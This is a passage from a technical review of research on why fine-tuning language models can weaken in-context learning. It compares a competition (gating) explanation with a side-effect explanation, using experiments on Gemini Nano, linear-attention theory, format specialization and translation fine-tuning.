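| Wiesa | Warsaw | Warsaw | Kjee | −1.51 | −15.28 |

The clearest case is Trrrrqe. Fine-tuning raised the log-probability of Qtbnaaa after the false statement from −52.36 to 0.00, and the model ignored the prompt completely. For Kaitlyn, the log-probability of Kingston rose from −25.71 to −0.12.

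Chan and colleagues also point out that the city from the fine-tuning data became more probable in all eight cases, even when the model didn't choose it. For Liz, the log-probability of London rose from −24.70 to −18.29, a roughly 600-fold increase in probability. London's probability was still only about one in 90 million.

### What the eight answers can support

From these results, Chan and colleagues conclude that "ICL can be transient even in real LLMs". The experiment shows that a language model can memorize an answer in fine-tuning and then give that answer even when the prompt contradicts it, which is an important part of the competition view. But this happened for two names out of eight, in one model. The researchers tested the model only before and after fine-tuning, so there is no curve to compare with the gradual rise and fall in small networks.

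Two of the four answers that followed the prompt were for Vzbiik and Mmojkr, the pairs the model had failed to learn, so it had no memorized answer to give. For the six pairs it did learn, it followed the prompt twice, gave the memorized city twice and produced a garbled string twice.

How well the model had memorized each pair doesn't explain why its answers varied. Without the false statement, it was practically certain of all four real cities. With the statement, it followed the prompt for Benjamin and Liz, gave the memorized city for Kaitlyn and wrote "Kjee" for Wiesa. A gate that compared g and h should have treated all four alike, unless "Kjheergg" was harder to copy after some names.

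The garbled answers are a bigger problem. "Kxxh" and "Kjee" match neither the city in the prompt, Kjheergg, nor the one in the fine-tuning data. For Cxx1h, the model gave Kxxh a probability of about 64%, Kjheergg 16% and the memorized Lkkl less than 0.1%. Both strings look like failed attempts to write Kjheergg, so fine-tuning may have damaged the model's ability to copy an unfamiliar word. Such damage might also explain why the probability of Kjheergg fell from almost 100% to about 75% for Vzbiik, even though the model had not learned that pair.

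The rise in the log-probabilities of the fine-tuning cities is also ambiguous. The log-probability of Plooqujhd after the false statement rose by about 14 units, although the model had not learned to connect that city with Vzbiik. Perhaps fine-tuning on these strings made them more likely after any question about where someone lives. Asking the same question about a name that wasn't in the fine-tuning data would have helped settle this.

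Two other checks are missing. One is a control model fine-tuned for as long on similar questions, but with the answers stated in the prompts, which would show whether memorizing was responsible. The other is a test on new tasks, which would show whether fine-tuning weakened ICL in general or only made the model prefer a few stored answers.

The results also changed with the wording. When the false statement named Toronto, the fine-tuned model almost always followed it, except in the case of Wiesa. Adding "The weather is fantastic" after a statement about Toronto made the memorized answers much less probable. When the statement named Hajduszoboszlo, a small Hungarian town, the model sometimes answered "Budapest", so it was evidently using the prompt without copying it exactly.

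Larger experiments suggest that this sensitivity is common. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 language models with false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London". Rewording the question alone could shift how often a model gave the memorized answer by as much as 95 percentage points. In a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, inserting 128 tokens of unrelated text about plant cells between the statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 29% to 93%. In some other model families, the same kind of filler had the opposite effect. An experiment with eight items and one main question format can't average out effects this large.

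### Other evidence for a gate in language models

Some evidence from larger models is consistent with a gate. If g improves with repetition, models should rely more on their weights for facts they have seen often in training. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of the 31 models gave the memorized capital more often for countries whose names are common in ordinary text. The largest model they tested, Qwen3-32B, did not show this pattern. One explanation they offer is that it had trained on so much text that it had learned even the rare facts well. That would fit the theory, since more repetition barely improves g once g is nearly perfect.

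Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025) found a closer parallel to the rise and fall in small networks. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, they followed language models during instruction fine-tuning, which trains them to carry out users' requests. When the prompt contradicted what the models had memorized, their reliance on the prompt first rose, then fell as fine-tuning continued. Measuring only once before and once after fine-tuning, as in the Gemini experiment, could miss this pattern.

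Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, compared three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with their instruction-tuned versions. When a prompt contained a short false claim, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball", the original models followed it 65% to 87% of the time, and the tuned versions 22% to 37%. When a longer, more convincing passage made the same claim, the tuned versions followed it at least 88% of the time, so they could still use the prompt. Mostly the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning, so Pandere and colleagues describe the change as gating.

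However, this shift need not come from the competition that Chan and colleagues describe. The models presumably had these facts stored before instruction tuning, so tuning didn't have to improve g for the preference to change. It may instead have trained the models to discount short claims that contradict well-known facts. The direction of the change also varies between models. In tests by Fouilhé and colleagues, memorized answers became about 21 percentage points more common in the instruction-tuned versions of Ministral-3, but about 13 points less common in those of Qwen3.

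### Does the gate apply to a pretrained model?

The best reply to the gaps in the Gemini experiment is that the theory doesn't require a particular training history. An ideal gate depends only on how well g and h perform now, so it doesn't matter whether h developed on handwritten characters or on a large part of the internet. When fine-tuning starts, a language model is good at reading prompts but hasn't learned where Cxx1h lives, much like a small network near the peak of its ICL. During fine-tuning, each repetition of the question improves g, and past some point the gate should switch to g.

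This is a good argument for expecting competition in both settings, but it is strongest for the ideal gate. The gate that Chan and colleagues show can be learned adds up the losses of g and h over earlier examples, so a long period in which relying on the prompt worked better could delay the switch. History can also affect what a model does with a newly memorized fact. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models given identical fine-tuning on the same new facts differed in how well they later retrieved them, depending on which forms of request they had trained on before. That experiment didn't test competition between memorized facts and prompts, but it gives reason to doubt that only the current state of g matters.

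In zero-shot fine-tuning, the prompt contains no relevant label. In the theory, h then has a loss of ln(1/ε), or about 6.9 in the worked example, while g starts at 2.3 before it has learned anything. The gate would therefore favor g from the first step, but ICL would get worse only if this carried over to prompts that do state an answer.

Chan and colleagues suggest how the preference could spread. If α has to change smoothly between similar prompts, the gate will also move towards g on prompts similar to those where memorizing is better. They proposed this for networks trained on a mixture of useful and useless contexts, but it fits the Gemini experiment well. The prompt "Kaitlyn lives in Kjheergg. Where does Kaitlyn live?" contains the question from the fine-tuning data word for word, so a gate that had learned to use g for the question alone might also use g here.

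A few-shot prompt about film reviews is much less similar to the fine-tuning data. If the gate is responsible, the damage should be greatest for questions close to that data and smaller for unrelated tasks. A broad loss of in-context learning would require a gate that could barely distinguish one kind of prompt from another.

The theory also implies that a model should keep using its prompts if fine-tuned on prompts that contain useful information. Some evidence supports this. Lee, Yoon and colleagues, in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, found that models tuned with relevant text in the prompt relied more on that text and less on stored knowledge, and the translation models in *Contrast Matters* kept their ICL when fine-tuning included suitable examples. These results also fit the side-effect view, since such training would exercise and repair the mechanisms that read the prompt.

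The gated model can't represent damage to those mechanisms. Because g is a separate table, memorizing a city can change how often the model uses h but can't make h worse at copying. Given the statement about Cxx1h, the gated model should put nearly all its probability on Kjheergg or Lkkl. Gemini Nano 1 answered "Kxxh", which probably can't be explained unless fine-tuning changes h itself.

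## The case that fine-tuning harms in-context learning by a different route

The zero-shot loss is computed on prompts without examples, so if training happens to change a weight that in-context learning (ICL) depends on, the loss doesn't rise and later steps don't correct the change. A model could therefore lose ICL without learning anything better to replace it.

In that case ICL would be unsupported. In the character-labelling experiment, by contrast, memorized labels outcompeted it even though it still worked.

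Fine-tuning on a task that doesn't reward ICL isn't enough by itself to damage it. Gradient descent leaves a weight alone when changing it wouldn't affect the loss, so something about the new task has to change the weights or habits that ICL uses. Lee and colleagues found one such cause in a model simple enough to solve exactly. Fine-tuning changes the weights that compare examples with the query because they distort a stored answer. Earlier work on language models attributed the damage to a habit of giving every answer in the same format.

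### A one-layer model of in-context learning

Lee and colleagues used the same kind of regression task as Carroll and colleagues, in which y = t·x plus noise and the model has to work out the task t from the (x, y) pairs in the prompt. Here each x is a list of d numbers, and the prompt ends with a new x, the query.

The model has one attention layer with a single head, and it uses linear attention. An ordinary head converts its query-key scores into positive weights that add up to 1. A linear head uses the raw scores and divides the total by the number of positions. Without the weights that are zero in every solution below, the prediction is

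ŷ = (1/(n + 1)) · Σ (q + xᵢ·Qx)(v·xᵢ + u·yᵢ)

where the sum runs over the n examples and the query itself, whose y is set to 0. The first bracket is the score for position i. It depends on the query-key weights, which consist of a number q and a block Q that compares xᵢ with x. The second bracket is the value the head copies from that position, and it depends on the value weights v and u.

In pretraining, every prompt contains many examples of a newly drawn task, so there is no single task worth memorizing. If the inputs are independent with variance 1 and the prompts are long, the best weights are Q = I (the identity matrix) and u = 1, with q and v both zero. The prediction is then

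ŷ = (1/(n + 1)) · Σ yᵢ(xᵢ·x)

In a simple form of in-context learning, each example contributes its y, weighted by how closely its x aligns with the query.

Suppose d = 5, the noise has variance 0.1 and t·x has variance 1. No model can have an average squared error below 0.1. Without examples, the pretrained model always predicts 0 and has an error of 1.1. Its error approaches 0.1 as the number of examples grows, although it needs at least five examples to do better than with none.

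### Why examples weaken the stored answer

Fine-tuning then continues on a single task, t₀, without examples. Lee and colleagues proved that the following weights reach the lowest possible zero-shot loss for any positive number w:

q = 1/w, Q = 0, v = w·t₀, u = 1

The value weights now store the task, and the block that compared examples with the query is zero.

The reason is that without examples, the head can only compare the query with itself. With the pretrained Q, the score would be x·x, the squared length of x, so the model would scale its stored answer differently for each input. Setting Q to zero makes the score constant and removes this distortion.

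It also gives every example the same score, whatever the example contains. With n examples in the prompt, the prediction becomes

ŷ = (1/(n + 1)) · [t₀·x + Σ (t₀·xᵢ + yᵢ/w)]

where the sum now covers only the examples. The stored answer, t₀·x, is still there, but the model divides it by n + 1. A single example halves it and adds a number that has nothing to do with the query. With many examples, these additions average out to about zero and the stored answer shrinks towards zero too, so the model again predicts 0 for every query.

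The fully fine-tuned model therefore has an error of 0.1 without examples and 1.1 with very many, even on the task it was trained for, and the error can be higher in between. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned models of this kind, the results matched the formula with w = 0.52, which gives an error of 2.58 with one example and 1.41 with 20. For the pretrained model in the same experiment, the theory gives an error of about 0.35 with 20 examples.

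The formula also contains only the sum of the examples' labels, so swapping labels between examples wouldn't change the prediction. Comparing correct with shuffled labels would detect this loss, but checking only whether examples reduce the error could miss it. On the opposite task, −t₀, the fine-tuned model's error falls from 4.1 without examples towards 1.1 with many, only because the examples dilute a wrong stored answer. That drop could be mistaken for learning from the prompt.

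### Updating only the value weights

If the change to Q causes the damage, freezing the query-key weights should prevent it. Lee and colleagues kept Q at its pretrained value and updated only the value weights. The best v is then t₀/(d + 4), and the zero-shot prediction is t₀·x multiplied by (x·x)/(d + 4). This prediction is too large for long inputs and too small for short ones, so the zero-shot error can't fall below 0.1 + 2/(d + 4), or about 0.32. With u = 1 and many examples, the error approaches 0.1 + 1/(d + 4)², or about 0.11, on every task.

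The weight u is the clearest example of what it means for ICL to be unsupported. It carries the examples' labels into the prediction, but it has no effect on the zero-shot loss because the query's own label is blank. Changing u from 1 to 0 would therefore destroy ICL without changing the loss. Plain gradient descent leaves u at its pretrained value because the loss gradient with respect to u is zero, but weight decay would slowly shrink it.

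Because the zero-shot loss leaves u undetermined, Lee and colleagues could add a second loss, the error on prompts with examples of t₀, and use it to choose u. With many examples, the value-tuned model predicts (v + u·t)·x, where t is the task shown in the prompt. If u = 8/9, the prediction gives the stored task, t₀, a weight of one ninth and the task learned from the prompt a weight of eight ninths. The prediction is exactly right when the prompt also shows t₀, but when it shows a different task, the stored part pulls the prediction toward the answer for t₀.

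The table gives the errors under each kind of training, with unlimited examples in the last two columns.

| Training | Trained task, no examples | Trained task, many examples | Opposite task, many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Fine-tuning of value weights | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning of value weights with the few-shot loss | 0.32 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

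Choosing u to suit t₀ increases error on other tasks more when prompts are short. With 20 examples, it adds about 0.09 to the error on the opposite task and 0.02 on an unrelated one, compared with the best u for each. Few-shot training can therefore improve ICL on the fine-tuned task while making it worse on others.

### The test on a language model

Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, on 1,000 humanities questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. Each training answer included reasoning written by GPT-4.1 mini. They applied low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, to different parts of the attention layers. The table shows percent accuracy with no examples in the prompt and with seven.

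| Weights adapted | Humanities, 0 examples | Humanities, 7 examples | STEM, 0 examples | STEM, 7 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.62 | 70.13 | 70.69 | 71.77 |
| Query, key and value | 69.30 | 66.06 | 68.27 | 66.72 |
| Value | 70.21 | 67.75 | 65.22 | 71.35 |
| Value, with the few-shot loss | 69.62 | 68.36 | 52.25 | 65.29 |
| Query | 66.05 | 68.57 | 67.42 | 71.17 |
| Key | 66.42 | 69.06 | 70.76 | 74.07 |

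Adapting all three sets of weights produced the pattern the theory predicts. Before fine-tuning, seven examples in the prompt raised humanities accuracy by 6.5 points. Afterwards they lowered it by 3.2 points, even though humanities was the trained subject. Adapting only the value weights gave a slightly larger zero-shot gain and did less harm to seven-shot accuracy, especially in science and mathematics (STEM). Adding the few-shot loss lowered seven-shot STEM accuracy by 6.5 points, which also fits the theory.

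Other results fit less well with the theory, in which changes to the query-key weights destroy ICL. Tuning only the value weights still reduced seven-shot humanities accuracy by 2.4 points and left the model doing worse with examples than without them. A bigger problem for the theory is that tuning only the query or only the key weights did less damage in humanities than tuning only the value weights, and seven-shot STEM accuracy rose with key-only tuning. However, the query-only and key-only models also learned less than half as much about the trained subject, so their weights may not have changed in the relevant way.

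The differences are also small for a test of 1,000 questions across four subject areas. With about 250 questions per area, each accuracy would have a standard error of nearly 3 points from the choice of questions, although comparing models on the same questions removes some of that error. The model may also have seen similar questions in earlier training, so Lee and colleagues tried a less familiar task, estimating the number of words in each question. With seven examples, the value-tuned model scored 47.76% and the fully tuned one 46.57%, a difference of only 1.19 points.

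He and Hu offer some further evidence that attention weights matter. On their easier test, with two arbitrary labels, they measured how much more accurate Llama-2-7B was with correct labels in the prompt than with swapped ones. This gap was 0.306 before fine-tuning. After 5,000 steps of instruction tuning, it fell to 0.188 when they updated all weights but was 0.302 when they froze the attention weights, though the confidence intervals for these two tuned models overlap. When they froze the MLP layers and updated attention, the gap was still 0.275, so changes to attention alone did not cause most of the drop.

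### Format specialization

An older version of the side-effect view concerns the form of a model's answers. In *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, Wang, Si and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a 13-billion-parameter language model, to answer "True" or "False" when asked whether one sentence follows from another. They then gave the model trivia questions, with one worked example in each prompt. After 300 steps of fine-tuning, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it gave one of those two answers over 99% of the time when prompted to translate from English to German.

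Wang and colleagues call this format specialization. Accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 17.58% to 0.15%, and scores on six of the eight test tasks dropped to nearly zero. The two exceptions were classification tasks with the same answer format as the training data. On one of them, accuracy with a single example rose from 46% to 73%.

They also showed that the model started learning the format before it had learned the task. They shuffled the training labels, which kept the answers "True" and "False" but removed their connection to the sentences. They compared the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the weights, on the original and shuffled data. At the start of fine-tuning, the two gradients were almost identical, with a cosine similarity close to 1, so the first steps would have changed the model in nearly the same way even with shuffled labels. After 400 steps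 the similarity had dropped to about 0.2, and by then nearly all the model's answers to trivia questions were already "True" or "False".

This timing is hard to reconcile with simple competition. If the model stopped following prompts before it could judge the sentences well, a better memorized solution can't have caused the change. In small networks trained from scratch, by contrast, in-context learning faded slowly while the networks got better at recalling memorized labels.

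The remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed supports the same conclusion. They first froze the model and trained only a soft prompt, a short series of adjustable vectors placed before the input and meant to absorb the format. They then trained the model with the soft prompt attached, and removed the prompt when testing other tasks. Accuracy on the trained task was 92.78%, slightly above the 92.06% from ordinary fine-tuning, while accuracy on the trivia questions stayed at 17.64%. The remedy was incomplete, because translation from English to German still got worse.

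Training on a mixture of sentence judgments and English-French translation also preserved most of the trivia accuracy, at 15.76%, presumably because the training answers no longer shared a single format. Trivia accuracy still fell to 0.03% when every training prompt for the sentence task included one worked example, so a lack of examples can't fully explain the damage. However, the added examples would have shown the same two-answer format, so they would not have discouraged the habit.

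It isn't clear how much in-context learning the model lost in these experiments. The facts needed for a trivia question are in the weights, and a single worked example mostly shows what an answer should look like. The model stopped following that example, but it might still have been able to learn a new mapping from inputs to the labels "True" and "False" in context.

### Losses that a change of format can reverse

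Later studies support the idea that a model can keep an ability but fail to show it in a particular format. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), fine-tuning for reasoning in Greek seemed to weaken common sense, with a loss of 3.0 points in all 12 fine-tuned versions. When the same questions required answers in a constrained format, there was a gain of 1.7 points. The earlier loss came from how the models wrote their long answers.

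A model's ability to use information in the prompt can similarly depend on format. Wang (2024), in *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, found that instruction-tuned models became worse at using information the user supplied when the prompt was wrapped in a chat template, the standard markers that separate the user's words from the model's. The effect was associated with a bias towards one conversational role. This kind of test is closer to ICL than a commonsense test is, because the answer has to come from the prompt.

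Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, distinguish sudden forgetting, caused by a few strongly conflicting updates, from gradual erosion, in which many weak effects add up. They reduced the erosion by giving the new training answers a different format from that of the behavior they wanted to protect, and the model still learned the new task.

Two studies of stored facts suggest how an early loss could be large but reversible. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about invented people and then trained it on facts about new ones. Accuracy on questions about the first group fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The researchers then retrained the model on half of those questions and tested it on the other half, which covered different people from the same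 group. Accuracy returned to nearly 100%, so the model must have kept the facts but lost the ability to produce them on request.

In a related experiment, the old facts partly came back without retraining on them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced the initial collapse in recall to new answers that all came from one part of the vocabulary. Learning them pushed the model's internal representations in a shared direction, which favored the new answers everywhere. As the model learned the individual new facts, this shift receded and many old facts became accessible again. A slower, more lasting loss followed as changes specific to individual facts accumulated.

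"True" and "False" are about as concentrated as answers can be, so a shared shift of this kind might also explain format specialization. But neither study measured ICL, and Wang and colleagues did not report a recovery with further training.

### The competition view's reply

A supporter of the competition view can point out that the model of Lee and colleagues does learn a memorized solution. Fine-tuning writes t₀ into the value weights, and this solution replaces the pretrained one because it has a lower loss on the training prompts. The zero-shot error can't fall below 0.32 while Q stays intact. It reaches 0.1 if Q goes to zero, but then ICL disappears. Lee and colleagues proved that near the best zero-shot solution, a small step that improves predictions from many examples makes zero-shot predictions worse. This tradeoff resembles the interference between ICL and memorization in narrow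 networks trained from scratch.

The reply is partly right, since storing the task creates the pressure on Q. But the memorized solution doesn't replace ICL. If it did, the model would still answer well on the trained task when the prompt contained examples, as the gated model would by switching to its stored answer. In the linear attention model, examples distort the stored answer, so after fine-tuning the model can properly use neither the stored answer nor the examples on a few-shot prompt.

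The conflict between the two solutions also depends on having only one attention head. With two heads, one could store t₀ while the other kept its pretrained weights. Because the query's label is blank, the second head would add nothing to a zero-shot prediction, so the model could reach an error of 0.1 and keep ICL. Lee and colleagues still found similar trends when they trained two-head models. A solution that preserved ICL was available, but the zero-shot loss did not favor it. This is more consistent with ICL being lost because the loss did not maintain it than with ICL being replaced by a better solution.

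The competition view could cover format specialization if the habit of answering "True" or "False" counted as a kind of memorized solution that overrides the prompt. This stretches the view considerably, because the habit is the same for every input and doesn't require correct answers, whereas the competition in small networks was between two ways of finding the right label.

### What a theory of optimal weights leaves out

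The results of Lee and colleagues describe the weights that minimize the loss, but not how quickly training reaches them. A short fine-tuning run might stop while Q is still mostly intact. Where several solutions have the same zero-shot loss, as with u or with two heads, which one training reaches depends on the starting point and the training method. The theory therefore can't predict whether ICL will disappear within 300 steps or 300,000.

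The pressure on Q may also be specific to linear attention. In an ordinary softmax head, the attention weights always add up to 1, so if the query were the only position available, it would get a weight of 1 whatever Q was, and fine-tuning would have no distortion to remove. Real zero-shot prompts contain many tokens, and fine-tuning can change how a model attends to them, but the parameters used to compare examples need not shrink to zero.

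The model also has no MLP layers, so it can store a task only in its attention weights. A language model could store much of what it learns outside its attention weights and change them less. t₀ is a single rule for every input, unlike the separate labels that the character-labelling network memorized or the eight cities in the Gemini experiment. Lee and colleagues call their language-model results "illustrative rather than conclusive".

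## Whether the loss depends on memorizing or on missing context examples

During zero-shot fine-tuning, a model learns to do the task from its weights, and it trains on prompts that contain no examples. If in-context learning (ICL) then gets worse, either change could be responsible. The competition view is that the solution stored in the weights causes the decline. The side-effect view is that a model could learn the task just as well and keep ICL, as long as training still rewarded using the prompt.

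Researchers can separate the effect of memorizing from the effect of missing context examples by fine-tuning models on one task and varying the examples in the prompt. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed comparison of this kind in *Training In-Context and In-Weights Mixtures Via Contrastive Context Sampling*, an updated version of *Contrast Matters*.

### One task, four kinds of prompt

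They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to translate English into German, Hindi, Lithuanian or Tamil, using 50,000 sentence pairs per language. They tested each model on general sentences and on sentences from a specialized field such as medicine or law, which gave 32 combinations of model, language and test set.

The training prompts differed only in the examples that came before the sentence to translate. Zero-context prompts had none. Random-context prompts had up to five translated sentences chosen at random, and similar-context prompts had up to five that closely resembled the sentence to translate. The contrastive mixture used random examples in half its prompts, similar ones in a quarter, and one similar example among random ones in the remaining quarter. About a tenth of its prompts also included a paraphrase of the sentence to translate, with the correct translation.

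The researchers then grouped the test prompts by how closely the best example resembled the sentence to translate. Their bar charts don't give numerical values, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the differences. Zero-context training improved translations when the similarity was low or medium. When it was high and the prompt nearly contained the answer, the models did worse than before fine-tuning in almost all 32 combinations. Random-context training lowered translation quality even more on these prompts. Similar-context training gave the worst results of the four training methods when no close example was available. The mixture was among the best at every level of similarity.

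Results were similar on two other tasks, writing database queries and turning requests in Spanish, German or French into structured commands. Random-context training again did poorly when the prompt contained a close example, while the mixture did well throughout.

Training with irrelevant examples therefore hurts ICL more than training with none. An unfamiliar prompt format can't be the only cause, because the random-context models had trained on prompts in the same format as the test prompts.

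### Scores for memory, context and copying

Malu and colleagues tracked three scores during training to see what the models were learning. The in-weights score compares a model's translation when the prompt contains random examples with its translation when the prompt contains none. If the two agree, the model is presumably relying on its weights.

For the in-context score, the prompt contains a paraphrase of the new sentence, with the correct translation, among random examples. The score is

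Σ K(x, xⱼ)·sim(ŷ, yⱼ) / Σ K(x, xⱼ)

where x is the new sentence, ŷ is the model's translation, and xⱼ and yⱼ are the sentences and translations in the prompt. K measures the similarity of two English sentences and sim that of two translations. A model gets a high score if its output resembles the translations of the sentences most like the new one.

The copying score uses the same prompt, but with the translations shuffled so that none is paired with its own sentence. It measures how closely the output matches any translation in the prompt other than the one now paired with the paraphrase.

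| Examples in training prompts | In-weights score | In-context score | Copying score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Rose steadily | Fell steadily | Fell |
| Similar | Lowest of the three | Steady or rising | Highest of the three |
| Contrastive mixture | Rose, slightly behind random | Steady or rising | Fell |

In-weights learning (IWL) increased about as much with the mixture as with random examples, but ICL declined only with random examples. If learning a task in the weights were enough to displace ICL, ICL should have declined in both cases.

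A steady in-context score is not always a good sign. When prompted to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials into Lithuanian, one of the similar-context models output the Lithuanian for "Each tablet contains 121.3 mg lactose", copied from an unrelated example in the prompt.

All three scores have weaknesses. The in-weights score doesn't check whether a translation is right, so a model that ignored its prompt and produced the same nonsense every time would get a perfect score. With random examples, the in-weights score could therefore have risen and the in-context score fallen for the same reason, that the model stopped using the examples. The mixture is more informative because a model that ignored every example would probably not have kept its in-context score.

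A model could also get a good in-context score by translating well from its weights, since the prompt contains the correct translation. But that can't explain why the mixture scored higher than random examples, because the random-context models relied on their weights at least as much and their score still fell.

The copying score, by contrast, can overstate copying. The correct translation is still in the shuffled prompt, paired with the wrong sentence, so the score counts a model as copying even if it translates correctly without using the examples. This would make the random-context and mixture models look worse than they are, yet they still copied less than the similar-context models.

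The scores also cover only the trained task. They measure whether a model can use a near-duplicate of the sentence it is translating, which is much narrower than learning a new mapping from examples. The mixture might preserve only the narrower ability. Lee and colleagues' linear attention theory gives some reason to expect this, since in that theory training on few-shot prompts helped mainly with the trained task and made ICL worse on others.

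### Two explanations of the same result

The gated model of Chan and colleagues is consistent with these results. Random examples help little in translating a new sentence, so the gate should favor the weights. When the prompt contains a close match, copying from it is more accurate, so a gate that can detect such prompts should use the match. The model may also explain why random examples were worse than none. If the gate learns to favor the weights on prompts full of examples, that preference should carry over to other prompts with examples more easily than one learned on bare sentences. The mixture result therefore contradicts only the strong claim that learning a task always displaces ICL.

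On the side-effect view, the mixture worked because it kept the models using ICL. In further experiments by Malu and colleagues, models kept the ability to use the kinds of example they had trained with, which fits this view well. Accuracy fell on test prompts with very close examples when the paraphrases were left out of the mixture, and on prompts with moderately close examples when the naturally similar sentences were left out.

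Malu and colleagues explain the pattern with a small model that averages its own prediction with the labels in the prompt. Its own prediction has a weight of 1, and each example has a weight of

exp(θ₁·s + θ₂)

where s is the example's similarity to the query, from about 0 for an unrelated example to 1 for an identical one. θ₁ sets how much similarity matters and θ₂ sets how readily the model uses any example. (A third parameter, which lets the model average all the labels when the examples are similar as a group, doesn't matter here.)

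Suppose θ₁ = 20 and θ₂ = −10. An identical example then has a weight of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and an unrelated one has a weight of about 0.00005. The model copies from a close match and otherwise uses its own prediction, which is the behavior the mixture rewards. Training on random examples rewards the model only for ignoring them, which it can do by lowering θ₂. If θ₂ falls to −30, even an identical example has almost no weight.

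A model can do well on random examples without ignoring the context entirely, though. With θ₁ = 20 and θ₂ = −10, it already does almost as well as it can on them, so it could keep its ability to use close matches with almost no effect on its performance there. The real models lost some of that ability anyway. Since their in-weights scores rose during training, unrelated examples must have influenced their answers at first. This would have lowered θ₂, and the training prompts contained few close matches to raise it again. This explanation combines both views, because the weights give better answers on the training prompts and nothing in training preserves ICL on other prompts.

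The small model doesn't explain the damage from zero-context training. A prompt without examples gives the model nothing to weigh, so training on such prompts shouldn't change how it weighs examples later. But the translation models became worse at using close matches. The cause must be something the small model leaves out, perhaps that a real transformer uses many of the same parameters for translating and for using examples.

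Random examples can sometimes help. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma-2 models on 23 difficult reasoning tasks from the Big-Bench Hard (BBH) benchmark, with randomly chosen examples of the same task in each prompt. With about 150 training items per task, the 27-billion-parameter model reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 72.6% after fine-tuning without examples and 64.2% with examples but no fine-tuning. The smaller models improved too.

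The difference from translation is probably that any example of a BBH task helps to show what the task is, whereas one translated sentence reveals little about how to translate another. So the important factor is whether the examples help, which depends on both the task and how researchers choose them. Still, the higher accuracy doesn't prove stronger ICL, because Bornschein and colleagues trained on every answer in the prompt, and each training step therefore also taught the model more about the task.

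A case where the context is useless and there is also nothing to memorize is harder to find. He and Hu's arbitrary-label test comes close, but only on the testing side. Llama-2-7B could not have memorized the arbitrary labels, yet it responded less to examples after instruction tuning of all its weights. Accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.3% with correct examples and rose from 36.3% to 43.5% with swapped labels, while accuracy without examples stayed at 49.2%. This favors the side-effect view, unless instruction tuning taught the model to rely on its weights in general, even where they held no answer.

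### Burstiness and the length of training

Random-context prompts resemble the non-bursty sequences in the character-labelling experiments, and the contrastive mixture resembles the runs that combined bursty and non-bursty sequences. Relevant examples helped ICL in both settings. However, ICL later faded in the small networks even on fully bursty data, and the translation models showed no sign of this.

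Contrast within the prompt doesn't explain the difference, because bursty sequences already mixed relevant and irrelevant images. Contrast wasn't essential in the translation experiments either. Once Malu and colleagues removed the paraphrases from the contrastive mixture, a simple combination of random-context and similar-context prompts did as well.

A more likely explanation is that the translation models didn't train long enough to memorize individual answers. They saw each of the 50,000 sentences as the query once per pass through the data. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues' theory, the crossover comes after a model has seen each query about 1,900 times, which would take 95 million training prompts here. The comparison is rough, because practice on one sentence also helps with others, but it suggests that "in-weights learning" in these experiments mostly meant getting better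 at translation generally rather than memorizing fixed answers.

In their theory, Malu and colleagues also assume that training is too short for the weights to become more accurate than a close example. If the weights were more accurate, ignoring the prompt could be the best policy even with the mixture. This could hardly happen on the prompts with paraphrases, since the example contains exactly the translation the model should give. The competition view would therefore also predict that ICL survives on these prompts. The experiments with the mixture show that a model can get better at a task without losing ICL, but they don't test what happens when a memorized answer is as good as the one in the prompt.

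### Learning new facts without losing older skills

If IWL and ICL traded off one for one, a model that memorized more would lose more ICL. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) provide an indirect check in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*. They trained four instruction-tuned models on 5,000 invented news articles that contradicted what the models had already learned, then tested them on the new facts and on older skills.

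The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC). In DiSC, a frozen copy of the model reads the first part of an article and predicts the next sentence. The model being trained must match those predictions without seeing the first part, so it has to store the information in its weights. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the third row, they chose the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, to limit the damage to other skills.

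| Training | New facts | BBH | Instruction following | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.5 | 53.7 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| Fine-tuning for the most new facts | 40.9 | 52.3 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| Fine-tuning with limited damage | 36.3 | 53.6 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 81.7 |
| DiSC | 44.2 | 54.1 | 77.7 | 44.3 | 76.2 |

How much a model learns doesn't determine how much of its earlier ability it loses. DiSC taught the model more facts than ordinary fine-tuning did, but lowered its mathematics score by about 6 points instead of 25. The model in training also saw less context with DiSC, which suggests that missing context isn't harmful in itself. Matching the frozen copy's predictions probably kept the model close to its earlier behavior.

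It is uncertain how much this result reveals about ICL. Padmanabhan and colleagues used few-shot examples in their evaluation but don't list which tests included them. Even if BBH did, a steady score wouldn't prove that the model was still learning from the examples, because it might have solved the tasks without them. Checking this would require a comparison with shuffled or missing examples. The model also trained on each article only once and answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, whereas the small networks memorized almost perfectly before they lost ICL.

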